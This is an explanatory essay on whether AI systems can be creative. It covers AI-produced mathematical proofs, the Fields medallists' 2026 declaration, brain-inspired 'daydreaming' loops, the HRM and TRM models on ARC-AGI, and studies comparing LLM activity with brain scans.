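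Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, said he hadn't seen a plausible example of an LLM coming up with "a genuinely new idea and/or concept" (The New York Times, 7 February 2026; reprinted in The Star as *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test*, 2026). He had been reassuring a student who worried that AI would make mathematicians obsolete. Hairer and several colleagues had just begun First Proof, an experiment that tests AI on questions from their own unpublished research. According to Scientific American, they wanted problems that required some originality, not just a mixture of standard techniques.

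His remark was reasonable in February, but the part about ideas was out of date by the end of May. Using fields of growing degree to place points in a plane was a new idea by any ordinary standard, since nobody had published it and an expert who came close had not pursued it. The result doesn't contradict the part about concepts, because the model used number fields, which mathematicians had invented long before. Inventing such a concept is much harder than finding a new use for one.

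### If understanding is the goal

On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight (quoted in *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, The Straits Times). Hairer was one of the 25, according to *Najtęższe umysły świata* in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita.

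The medallists accept that AI can now solve major open problems. In the past, whoever solved a famous problem had usually found a new method or concept, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified for years until it reached the textbooks. The medallists object that companies that treat such problems as benchmarks may get the answers without that understanding. A Chinese report, 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), summarizes a further point, that even correct and new ideas from AI won't become a real part of mathematics unless mathematicians develop them and connect them to the rest of the subject.

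More than 7,000 people had signed within a week. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding keeps changing. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. An AI's proof may also take many mathematicians to interpret, as some human proofs do.

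Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, gives an example of how an attempt at a problem can be valuable even when it fails. When he was about 11, he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but along the way he rediscovered an old result. If you write down the nth powers and keep taking differences, you end up with the same number repeated, n × (n − 1) × … × 1. For example, the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 have differences 7, 19, 37, 61. Taking differences again gives 12, 18, 24, and a third time gives 6, 6.

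The declaration is about what mathematics is for, and it doesn't deny that machines can be creative. But it affects how valuable their products are, and by this standard the unit distance proof did better than the Navier–Stokes proof, at least at first. Alon and colleagues' version takes only a few pages, and Wang says that a graduate student with a course or two in algebraic number theory has the background to read it. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Bloom, Sawin and others soon used similar techniques to settle another of Erdős's problems, the sum-product conjecture. Bloom had already thought about that problem quite a bit, and says that people try harder once they know something might be possible.

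The Navier–Stokes paper was 166 pages long. According to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*, it contained little of the explanation that mathematicians normally provide. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who signed the declaration, compares such proofs to being airdropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it.

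## Proposals to give language models a default mode

People posed the problems behind both proofs and told the models to work on them. An LLM does nothing between prompts, whereas people keep thinking when nobody has asked them anything. They sometimes solve a problem more easily after putting it aside for a while, an effect psychologists call incubation. Several designers want to give LLMs something similar. They usually copy the brain's supposed division of labour, in which the default mode network (DMN) produces associations and the executive control network (ECN) judges them.

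### The day-dreaming loop

The best-known proposal is a 2025 essay, *LLM Daydreaming*, by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI. It starts from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's question of why LLMs, which know so much, had apparently made no major breakthrough. Gwern suggests two reasons. An LLM's weights are frozen, so it can't learn from its own work, much like a person with severe amnesia, and Gwern knows of no such person who produced major new ideas. LLMs also lack the background thinking that makes a pun or a forgotten worry pop into someone's head.

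The proposed remedy for the second problem is a loop:

1. Draw two facts at random from a store.
2. Ask an LLM, the generator, for a link between them that isn't obvious, such as an analogy or a hypothesis.
3. Ask a critic, also an LLM, to score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. If the scores are high, add the idea to the store. Then start again.

A store of 10,000 facts contains about 50 million pairs, and each added idea creates another 10,000 pairs, so Gwern expects the loop to be hard to exhaust. Combining two facts at a time should be enough, because the loop can later combine a stored link with a third fact. The loop would miss sets of three facts that are interesting together but dull in every pair, though Gwern thinks these are too rare to matter.

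Most pairs lead nowhere, so the loop is expensive. Gwern guesses, by analogy with people, that it would cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use. Gwern also mentions a factor of 100 for a single task, but doesn't show a calculation for either figure. Few users would pay that much for an occasional insight. Developers might instead run the loop themselves and train smaller, cheaper models on the results.

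Gwern writes "I don't know" about how the brain does this, and offers the loop as an example of what an answer might look like. Gwern bases the link to the DMN on the network's activity during daydreaming and on personal experience that stray thoughts stop during hard work and surge in the breaks.

In 2023, FunSearch already had much the same structure as Gwern's proposal, but with programs instead of facts. Gwern's system would draw facts at random instead of favouring the good ones. It would also use an LLM's opinion instead of code as the critic, which is the riskier change.

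### Vague links and repeated facts

The software engineer Sean Goedecke was already trying to build something like this when Gwern's essay appeared. His *Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas* describes trying five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. When given two unrelated ideas, the models produced vague links between them. For fungal networks and touch screens, for example, they might suggest touch screens that "leverage the networked nature of mycelium", without a workable account of what that would be.

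Drawing random facts was also surprisingly hard, because a model asked repeatedly for one kept returning the same few. Goedecke instead asked Claude Opus for twenty facts at a time about one discipline after another and pasted them into a file. Filling the prompt with poetry and other unrelated material, to imitate a mind half-occupied with several things, made no difference, as the models simply answered the question.

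Goedecke got better results by restricting the store to mechanisms and giving the system a specific problem in a field Goedecke knew well enough to judge the answers. The system then produced "a few genuinely novel ideas" that looked promising. This is one person's impression of a prototype, without a comparison against asking the models for ideas directly. The loop also improved when it had a problem to solve, which meant it was no longer daydreaming.

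Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison for the loop's central step in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*. They asked people and seven LLMs to invent features for ten everyday products. Half the time, the task was to borrow from a randomly chosen source, such as a cactus when designing a backpack. The rest of the time, it was to look for something users needed. Other people then rated the ideas from 1 to 5.

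The random source raised the average originality of people's ideas from 2.57 to 2.93, but gave the LLMs no overall benefit. With closely related pairs, the LLMs did worse than with no source. The two best models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, gained 0.12 points on the more distant half of the pairs and 0.24 on the most distant tenth. Liu and colleagues suggest that LLMs already produce fairly remote ideas unaided, so only a very remote source leads them to new ones.

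Gwern suspected that the most distant pairs might matter most, and these results support that. A better loop would choose distant pairs deliberately. But it would then depend even more on its critic, because the raters tended to find more original ideas less feasible (correlation −0.74).

### Generative System 3

In *Artificial Creativity*, Juan Carlos Chávez-Autor proposes Generative System 3, which adds a gain controller to the generator and the critic. The controller sets how widely the system searches. The idea comes from research on brain chemicals such as dopamine and noradrenaline, which seem to affect whether people explore or concentrate.

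In each cycle, the generator proposes several candidates and the critic gives each one a score from 0 to 1. The controller then sets the generator's temperature for the next cycle:

T = Tmin + (Tmax − Tmin) × σ(α + η × δ)

δ is the best score in this cycle minus the average of recent best scores. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so the temperature always stays between its limits. α sets the temperature when scores are as expected, and η sets how strongly a surprise changes it.

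Suppose the limits are 0.5 and 1.5, α is 0, η is 5 and the recent average is 0.6. If the best new candidate scores 0.6, the temperature is 1. If it scores 0.8, δ is 0.2, σ(1) is about 0.73 and the temperature rises to 1.23. If it scores 0.4, the temperature falls to 0.77.

The choice of η matters a lot. Chávez-Autor calls it a small constant, but scores can differ by at most 1, so if η is 0.1, even the largest possible success would raise the temperature only from 1 to about 1.02.

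### Should success widen the search?

The formula makes the system search more widely after a success and more narrowly after a failure. This seems backwards, because someone who has just found a promising idea usually wants to develop it, and someone who is stuck needs to try something different.

The moving average makes this worse. If the system gets stuck at a best score of 0.4 and each new score counts for 30% of the average, the average falls to about 0.41 within ten cycles. δ is then almost 0 and the temperature is back to about 0.99. The system never searches more widely than its default, however long it stays stuck.

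A theory of the brain also suggests the opposite. *Locus Coeruleus tracking of prediction errors optimises cognitive flexibility* describes Gary Aston-Jones and Jonathan Cohen's adaptive gain theory, which concerns the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem region that releases noradrenaline. In this theory, when a task becomes less rewarding, the region switches to a pattern of activity that favours giving up on the task and exploring. Chávez-Autor cites this region as part of the inspiration for the gain controller, but copying the theory would mean putting a minus sign in front of η.

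Engineers have mostly chosen the opposite rule too. *TurboEvolve* (2026) argues for trying more candidates in each round when an evolutionary search is stuck and fewer when it is making progress. *Directing to Diversify* (2026) describes a search that, after a long stagnation, restarts from its best solutions and temporarily explores more.

*AdaEvolve* (2026) gives a formula that can be compared directly with Chávez-Autor's. Leaving out a tiny constant, it is

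chance of exploring = 0.1 + 0.6 ÷ (1 + √G)

where G is a running average of the squared relative improvements. A stuck search has G = 0 and explores 70% of the time. AdaEvolve beat open-source rivals across 185 problems, but this formula probably deserves little of the credit. If every round improved the best score by 10%, which would be spectacular, G would be 0.01 and the search would still explore about 65% of the time. AdaEvolve also moves computing power to the most productive populations and, when progress stops everywhere, asks an LLM for a new approach. Those parts seem more likely to explain its results.

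Chávez-Autor's rule could still suit some tasks. A story can become incoherent at a high temperature, and lowering the temperature is then the right response to a low score. But a low score may mean that the ideas are incoherent or stale, and δ can't distinguish the two. The controller would also need a measure of the candidates' novelty. The paper defines one, but the controller doesn't use it.

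A developer could also let the system learn when to raise the temperature. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) did this during reinforcement learning, and its models outscored fixed-temperature ones on five mathematics benchmarks. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) got similar benefits by learning the temperature from the model's internal state. Both papers measured correct reasoning rather than creativity, but their methods did not require a theory of noradrenaline.

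### Predictions without an experiment

*Artificial Creativity* reports no experiment. It does set out four ablations and predicts their results, which makes it easier to test than most designs based on the brain:

| Change | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Replace the critic's scores with random or constant ones | Less useful ideas at the same level of novelty |
| Freeze the temperature | No alternation between wide and narrow search, and less variety between runs |
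| Use a linear or exponential formula | A different balance of novelty, usefulness and variety, with less stability |
| Average the scores over a longer period | More coherent long texts, but slower adaptation |

Chávez-Autor would count the design as a failure on a task unless it produced more useful ideas than fixed-temperature systems at equal novelty, varied more between runs, and showed signs of alternation. This standard is demanding, but almost any system with a working critic would meet the first requirement, so meeting it would be little evidence about the brain. The list of ablations omits the most informative one, which is reversing the sign of η to see whether the results improve.

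As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a trial of the complete design. Similar proposals are common, and many have also had little testing. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) includes a module for mind-wandering. *TinyTim* (2025) trains a generator on James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, and cites the coupling of the default mode network and the executive control network as a reason for separating free association from judgement. *Dreaming Is Not a Bug* (2026) has an idle agent write strange stories at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.8. *SCM* (2026) takes random walks between stored facts during a simulated sleep, but its benchmark covers only facts that users stated, so it doesn't test whether the walks produce anything useful.

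### Taking a brain-inspired loop apart

The most thorough test of a related design comes from an independent researcher. Ono Filho (2026), in *Interrupting the Loop*, built a loop modelled on the default mode, executive and salience networks, then took it apart in 24 conditions. The LLMs had only had their first round of training, on predicting text. Each started from one sentence, such as one about a baker whose count of the loaves was different every morning, and had to keep writing for 4,500 tokens. Another LLM scored short passages from 0 to 10. With the main model, the average scores for surprise were:

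| Version | Surprise |
|---|---:|
| No changes | 0.45 |
| Penalty for repeating words | 1.60 |
| Penalty, plus a change of subject every 150 tokens | 3.02 |
| Full brain-inspired loop | 2.70 |

The unmodified model soon got stuck repeating itself. Most of the improvement came from inserting phrases such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name," at regular intervals. The full loop also monitored the text for significant moments, as the salience network supposedly does in the brain. Interrupting at those moments worked no better than interrupting equally often at regular intervals (3.09 and 3.08).

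The loop's critic rejected all 80 passages it reviewed, so it had no effect. Ono Filho then tried a critic that could delay an interruption when the writing was going well. It approved 40 of 300 passages, but the results were no better than when a clock timed the interruptions. On one of the other two models, the full loop produced more surprising text than the simple interruptions, apparently because clearing the old text stopped the model from continuing to produce website boilerplate.

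These scores measure surprise in short passages. When the judge read the whole text, no version scored above 2.5 on any measure, because the text changed subject often and kept starting over. Some of the apparent benefit came from the model copying its own earlier passages when an inserted phrase was repeated. Without the copied passages, interruptions added 1.19 points instead of 1.42.

Ono Filho also tried interruptions on bin packing, one of FunSearch's problems, where a program can check the answers. The model wrote an average of 9.2 working programs per run instead of 2.0, but the best program was no better. More variation didn't help without a process that selected good programs and built on them.

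*ReMIND* (Sato, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a design based on REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. A "wake" model writes about two concepts, such as time and space, at temperature 0. A "dream" model gets the same prompt at temperatures of up to 10. At temperature 10, two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% become almost equally likely (53% and 47%). A judge then picks out one new idea from the dream text, and the wake model writes it up. In one run, the dream model compared the relatedness of time and space to a pulley, and the wake model developed the comparison into a coherent but speculative account.

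Novelty rose clearly for time and space with many combinations of models, and less for the periodic table and tarot. It hardly rose for mathematical tilings and traditional crafts, where the first answers had already scored well. GPT-5.2 gave all the scores, and no people rated the ideas. The comparison also favours the design, because final texts existed only when the judge had found something new, while the baseline included every first answer. Keeping only the most novel first answers might have raised their average too.

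### Is this more than generate and test?

The design that did best on problems with measurable results was not based on brain science. In *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) applied Donald Campbell's generate-and-test theory of creative thought to five LLMs on 12 scientific tasks. In the generating stage, the researchers gave the models only a brief summary of each task, so that the details wouldn't steer them towards familiar methods. The models received the full description when they wrote the code.

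The researchers scored creativity by multiplying originality, usefulness and non-obviousness. The top 1% of proposals averaged 0.530 with limited information and 0.462 with full information. A prompt that asked for analogies, which is closer to Gwern's generator, scored 0.429. Experts who rated successful proposals without knowing which method had produced them also found the limited-information ones less obvious than the analogies.

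For the testing stage, Xu and colleagues trained a model on the results of about 40,000 earlier proposals for the same tasks. The model could discard half of the new proposals while keeping 82% of the most useful ones. LLMs asked to judge the proposals, like the critic in Gwern's loop, kept far fewer. Adding both stages to an existing system for scientific discovery improved its final results on all five tasks. In one case, an idea from the physics of superconductors led to a better program for spotting unusual data.

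This supports part of Gwern's intuition, since a model can find useful ideas in distant fields when it isn't focused too closely on the problem. But the method only works on tasks whose results a program can measure, because the selector is trained on those results.

The brain analogy mainly adds two suggestions to generate-and-test: run the process when nobody has asked a question, and adjust how widely it searches. Nobody has shown that running the process without a question works better than using the same computing power to answer one. Engineers were already adjusting the breadth of search, and Chávez-Autor's version may adjust it in the wrong direction. The analogy has helped people come up with designs that may yet prove useful, but they haven't learned from it how to build the critic, which is the hardest part.

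### The breakthroughs that came without daydreaming

Gwern's premise no longer holds after the unit distance and Navier–Stokes proofs, though it was reasonable for chatbots in 2025. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, neither proof came from a loop that combined random facts. OpenAI may have used a similar loop to produce training data, as Gwern predicted developers would, but an LLM can evidently make a major discovery without daydreaming while it works.

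The unit distance proof also suggests why starting from a question is useful. It joined two distant subjects, points in the plane and infinite towers of number fields. Drawing two topics at random from a store of 10,000 would give about a one in 50 million chance of picking that pair. Starting from Erdős's question fixes one topic and leaves about 10,000 possibilities for the other, though the model still had to identify which was worth pursuing.

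Gwern's argument is stronger for discoveries that answer no existing question. The essay quotes Picasso's complaint that computers "can only give you answers". A daydreaming loop might find a connection that nobody would have thought to ask about. To test this, researchers could give one copy of a model random pairs of facts and another a long list of open questions, allow both the same amount of computing, and have experts compare the best results without knowing which copy produced them.

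## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model: testing a brain-inspired design

Few of the designs for giving LLMs a default mode have been properly tested. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), another brain-inspired design, has been properly tested by people who didn't build it. Its best-known results are on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle has two or three examples of a grid before and after some change, such as filling in every enclosed space. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

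Finding an unfamiliar rule is only one part of creativity. In these puzzles, someone else has chosen the rule, and there is one right answer, which a program can check. The puzzles don't test whether a system can find a question worth asking or judge an idea nobody has had before.

### A slow module and a fast one

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites three findings about the brain. Higher areas of the cortex combine information over longer periods than lower areas do. These levels work at different speeds, such as those of slow theta waves (4–8 cycles per second) and fast gamma waves (30–100). The brain also has many feedback connections, which let it refine its first interpretations.

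HRM consists mainly of two small transformers, each with its own state, a set of numbers that it keeps updating. The fast module updates its state at every step:

new fast state = F(old fast state, slow state, puzzle)

The slow module waits until the fast one has taken several steps:

new slow state = S(old slow state, fast state)

In the published version, the fast module takes two steps, then the slow module takes one, and this cycle runs twice. The slow module is meant to plan while the fast one works out the details. Ordinary recurrent networks tend to settle early, after which further steps change very little. In HRM, each slow update gives the fast module something new to work on.

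The program then reads an answer from the slow state. An outer loop repeats the process for up to 16 rounds, feeding both states back in each time, and a small extra component learns when to stop. During training, the program adjusts the weights after every round, so the model learns to improve on its previous attempt. Sixteen rounds of six updates, each through four layers, add up to 384 layers of processing, yet the model has only 27 million parameters (adjustable numbers).

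Wang and colleagues also link the outer loop to the brain, citing research on how brain rhythms affect when learning happens. But they cite an earlier network too, the Universal Transformer, which loops and learns when to stop.

Wang and colleagues compared the trained model with recordings from the mouse cortex, using the participation ratio, which measures roughly how many independent ways a group of cells or units varies. If activity varies equally in ten directions, the ratio is 10, and if it varies in only one, the ratio is 1. HRM's slow module had a ratio of 89.95, about three times the fast module's 30.22. Similarly, the ratio in higher areas of the mouse cortex was 2.25 times that in lower areas. The two modules had about the same ratio before training, so the difference came from learning. The resemblance is interesting, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is only a correlation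 and doesn't show that the difference helps the model solve puzzles.

### Replacing the hierarchy

HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the benchmark, after training on about 1,000 puzzles. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a general-purpose reasoning model, scored 34.5%. An ordinary transformer that Wang and colleagues trained on the same data scored only 21%. HRM had the adaptive outer loop as well as the hierarchy, so this comparison couldn't show how much each contributed to its higher score.

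ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested how much the two modules contributed. Its analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, reports that HRM scored 32% on a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which is impressive for such a small model, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The researchers then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the system. The transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM, although nobody had tuned it and HRM used more computing power. When both had only one round, they did equally well.

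The outer loop made a much bigger difference than the hierarchy. Allowing a single refinement raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight rounds instead of one doubled it. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports that the loop raised the score from 19% to 39%, while the hierarchy raised it from 35.7% to 39.0%. On 400 puzzles, the loop would add about 80 correct answers and the hierarchy about 13. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) also cites the later analyses as evidence that HRM's gains came largely from recurrence.

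The loop helped mostly during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one, even when both answered after a single round. So HRM's success on these puzzles doesn't depend much on running more rounds for the hard ones, although the comparison with deliberate human thought would suggest that it does.

ARC Prize also found that HRM learned most of what it needed from the test puzzles. Its training data included the worked examples from those puzzles, but not the answers it had to produce. When the researchers trained it on only those examples, without the other 560 puzzles, it still scored 31%.

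When HRM answers a puzzle, it receives the new grid and an ID number but not the worked examples, so it must already have learned which rule goes with that ID. It therefore can't attempt a puzzle that wasn't in its training data, whereas a person can try to work out the rule from the examples. HRM can learn unfamiliar rules, but each batch of them requires another training run.

### A smaller model without the biology

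Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, thought the biological arguments made it hard to tell which parts of HRM were useful and why. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) drops those arguments. A single two-layer network keeps a current answer and working notes. It revises the notes six times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats.

TRM has 7 million parameters, about a quarter as many as HRM. It scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with HRM's 40.3% and 5.0% on the same public puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) gave the TRM paper first prize in that year's competition.

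Jolicoeur-Martineau ran ablations on very hard Sudokus, where the best version of TRM solved 87.4% and HRM solved 55.0%. Using two separate networks, as HRM does, lowered TRM's score to 82.4%. HRM also saves memory in training by sending the error back through only the last two of six updates. Wang and colleagues chose this shortcut partly because they thought the brain was unlikely to do the full calculation, but using it in TRM caused a much larger drop, from 87.4% to 56.5%.

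TRM keeps one part of HRM's design under a different name. It still has two states, one of which changes more often than the other, and Jolicoeur-Martineau says that calling them "answer" and "reasoning" has no direct influence on the algorithm. The number of states does matter, since TRM solved 71.9% of the Sudokus with one and 77.6% with seven. She says the one-state model does worse because it has to store its answer in the space it needs for working. Her explanation doesn't depend on biology, but a supporter of HRM could fairly say that ideas from the brain had led to a good structure for the wrong reason. Even this structure may not be essential, as *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites a newer model with a single state.

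TRM also has some of HRM's limitations. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that TRM's accuracy fell to zero when the puzzle ID was blank or random. Voting across its answers to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, such as rotated or recoloured versions, added 10.75 points. HRM and TRM also give one fixed answer to each question, which suits Sudoku but not open-ended tasks such as thinking of unusual uses for a brick.

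### A planner modelled on the prefrontal cortex

Brain-inspired parts did better in an ablation of a planner by Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*. They had noticed that LLMs could often spot an illegal move when asked about it, but still made such moves while planning. Their Modular Agentic Planner therefore gives separate copies of GPT-4 different jobs:

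1. A task decomposer sets an intermediate goal.
2. An actor proposes moves, and a monitor rejects illegal ones and explains why.
3. A predictor works out where each legal move would lead, and an evaluator estimates how far that is from the goal. The planner uses them to search two moves ahead.
4. An orchestrator decides when the planner has reached a goal.

Mondal and colleagues match these jobs to parts of the prefrontal cortex. The monitor corresponds to the anterior cingulate cortex, which helps detect conflicts. The predictor and evaluator correspond to the orbitofrontal cortex, and the decomposer and orchestrator correspond to the very front of the prefrontal cortex.

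They tested the planner on the Tower of Hanoi, in which you move disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. They rewrote it as a puzzle about lists of numbers, so that GPT-4 couldn't simply recall a solution. With three disks, the results were:

| Version | Problems solved | Illegal moves |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 alone | 11% | 30% |
| GPT-4 with two worked examples | 46% | 12% |
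| Several copies of GPT-4 debating | 25% | 24% |
| Full planner | 74% | 0% |
| Planner without task decomposer | 50% | 0% |
| Planner without search | 32% | 0% |
| Planner without monitor | 27% | 31% |

This is good evidence that the division of labour helps. Several copies of GPT-4 without specialized jobs did much worse, so the planner's advantage didn't come just from having more copies. The planner also had a description of a good strategy for breaking the problem down, but giving GPT-4 the same description raised its best score only to 50%. Without the monitor, the planner did worse than GPT-4 with two examples, so the other modules weren't enough to make it a good planner.

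The evidence that neuroscience was the right source for the design is weaker. Mondal and colleagues removed modules but didn't replace them with similar ones designed without neuroscience. For example, a few lines of ordinary code could replace the monitor in the Tower of Hanoi by checking whether each move follows the rules. The planner also draws on reinforcement learning, which already had actors, critics and models that predict the next state. The monitor had no obvious equivalent in reinforcement learning, but Mondal and colleagues say it was needed because LLMs tend to break rules, which is an engineering reason.

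In Easterbrook and Momennejad's *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, Ida Momennejad says the brain inspired both the modules' roles and how they interact. If so, this planner is a successful example of the hybrid route. It may not stay useful because newer reasoning models check many of their own steps. Planning is also only part of creative work, and in this task the goal and the legal moves are known from the start.

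### Where general-purpose models stand

Large general-purpose models have since overtaken both small models on ARC-AGI. ARC Prize's *Results* lists these scores for models released in November 2026, shown here with the earlier results:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| HRM, public puzzles | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| HRM, hidden puzzles | 32% | 2% |
| TRM, public puzzles | 44.6% | 7.8% |
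| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% |
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

Two people who tried a private set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

These models are vastly larger than HRM and have learned from far more data, so the scores don't show that their designs are better for their size. Some may also have become familiar with this kind of puzzle. In 2025 ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colors ARC puzzles use for those numbers, although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC.

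ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for because it consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 with the standard setup, in which it could carry forward only its own notes. With a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning, it scored 99.9% and needed fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of the levels. GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

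GPT-6 Astra also made a small invention without being asked, a compact notation for the games with entries such as "retract10 to2" for moving part of a mechanism. But the games have fixed rules and goals, and ARC Prize is still working out how to test open-ended innovation.

ARC Prize's cost figures fit the NeuroAI argument about energy. At electricity prices, the energy a player's brain uses per game is worth less than a tenth of a cent, while GPT-6 Astra's runs cost about $17,000 to $50,000 each. However, those run costs cover more than electricity, and each run included many games.

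### Where a good idea came from

An ablation can't show whether Wang and colleagues took the idea for HRM's outer loop from brain research or from the Universal Transformer, because removing the loop would lower the model's score by the same amount either way.

An idea can also help researchers even if the final system doesn't use it. Jolicoeur-Martineau developed TRM by simplifying HRM, so an attempt to imitate the brain led to a better model that doesn't need the biological explanation. Testing the networks can't show whether, without HRM, someone would have reached the same design from the Universal Transformer or nobody would have tried.

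Even a published explanation of where an idea came from can mislead, because designers can notice a resemblance to the brain after building something that works.

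## Comparing language models with people thinking up new ideas

HRM's designers set out to imitate the brain. Most LLM developers didn't, but LLMs could have come to resemble brains anyway. If good ideas depend on representing things roughly as people do, the best LLMs should resemble brains more than weaker ones do. Researchers have looked for a resemblance in both the models' internal activity and their answers to creativity tests.

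### Comparing patterns of activity

Representational similarity analysis compares a brain scan with an LLM by looking at the relationships between patterns of activity, because a spot in the brain has no counterpart among the model's artificial neurons. Researchers present the same objects to a person and a model, then measure how much the activity in each differs between every pair of objects. The difference is 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns of activity, so identical patterns have a difference of 0.

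Suppose the objects are a brick, a stone and an umbrella:

| Pair | Brain | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Brick and stone | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Brick and umbrella | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Stone and umbrella | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Model A's numbers are smaller than the brain's, but the pairs are in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. Model B's activity is most similar for the brick and the umbrella, and its rank correlation with the brain is −0.5.

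Brain scans are noisy, so even two people's results don't match closely. To account for this, researchers divide the model's score by a noise ceiling, which is how well one person's results match the average of everyone else's. If the model scores 0.05 and the ceiling is 0.10, they report a likeness of 0.5. This means only that the model matches a person's results half as well as the average of other people's results does.

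### Larger models look more like the default mode network

*Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026) used fMRI scans of 170 people, eight of whom had to be dropped, doing the Alternate Uses Task (AUT). Each person saw about 23 objects, thought briefly about each, and reported their most original idea, such as using a kite as paper to write on. The researchers gave nearly the same instructions to 24 LLMs with between 270 million and 72 billion parameters. They recorded the activity in every layer of each model and used the layer that best matched the brain activity.

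Just before the models began to answer, larger models resembled the default mode network (DMN) more closely (r = 0.55), as did models that scored higher on the AUT, as judged by another LLM (r = 0.52). Both correlations weakened once the models had written their answers. Comparing models from different companies may partly explain this, since both correlations were still above 0.9 among the five models in Google's Gemma 3 family.

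As a control task, the researchers also had the same people name a typical property of each object, such as a kite being rectangular. Their control network was the somatomotor network, which deals mainly with movement and touch. Neither larger models nor models with higher AUT scores were reliably more like the DMN in the control task, or more like the somatomotor network during the AUT. In the control task, the correlation between model size and likeness to the DMN was only 0.09.

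You would expect this pattern if the likeness had something to do with creative thinking, but a significant correlation in one task and a non-significant one in another don't show that the two correlations differ. A rough test of the difference between 0.55 and 0.09, treating them as independent, gives P = 0.09.

### What the likeness might be

Within each task, the models' prompts differed only in the name of the object. So before a model answered, the researchers could measure only how it represented the objects, not its ideas. A model could do well by representing a brick as more similar to a stone than to an umbrella, which it could easily have learned from text.

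That would also explain why overall likeness was often similar in the two tasks. When the researchers used the last token of the prompt, the median likeness to the DMN was 0.44 for the AUT and 0.34 for the control task, but half the models were more like the brain in the AUT and half in the control task. When they averaged over all the tokens instead, 23 of the 24 models were more like the brain in the AUT. None of the other six comparisons between the tasks showed a reliable difference.

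A transformer has a separate pattern of activity for every token, and researchers have to reduce these to one pattern per object. The two main correlations also depend on how they do this. The correlation with size came from using the last token's pattern, and the correlation with AUT scores came from averaging the patterns across tokens. Each correlation was weaker with the other method.

Ismayilzada and colleagues corrected their P values for three tests, and the one in the executive control network was no longer significant after the correction. They ran six tests if you count both ways of reducing the tokens. After correcting for six, the correlation with size is still significant (P = 0.03), but the correlation with AUT scores isn't (P = 0.07). The AUT correlation also depends quite heavily on the smallest model, and falls to 0.40 without it.

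The correlation with size is therefore fairly solid, and it survived when the researchers chose each model's best layer using one group of people and tested it on another. But larger models are better at almost everything, so it doesn't tell us much about creativity in particular. (The researchers also tried replacing the prompt with blank or meaningless text, and the correlations disappeared. This control seems to have removed the object's name as well as the instructions, so it can't show that the instructions mattered.)

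### Creativity training and reasoning training

The same team also asked whether further training makes a model more or less like the brain of someone having a good idea. Four people had rated each human answer from 1 to 5 for creativity. The researchers split the brain scans into those for answers that scored at least 2 and those for lower-scoring answers, then compared both groups with several versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They trained one version to write answers that were novel, surprising, varied and good. Another had been trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to solve problems step by step.

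After the models had written their answers, the likeness to the DMN, using the last token, was:

| Version | More creative ideas | Less creative ideas | Median answer length |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary instruction training | 0.11 | 0.33 | 261 words |
| Creativity training | 0.28 | 0.08 | 28 words |
| Reasoning training | −0.09 | 0.17 | 852 words |
| Imitation of the creativity data | 0.58 | 0.40 | 9 words |

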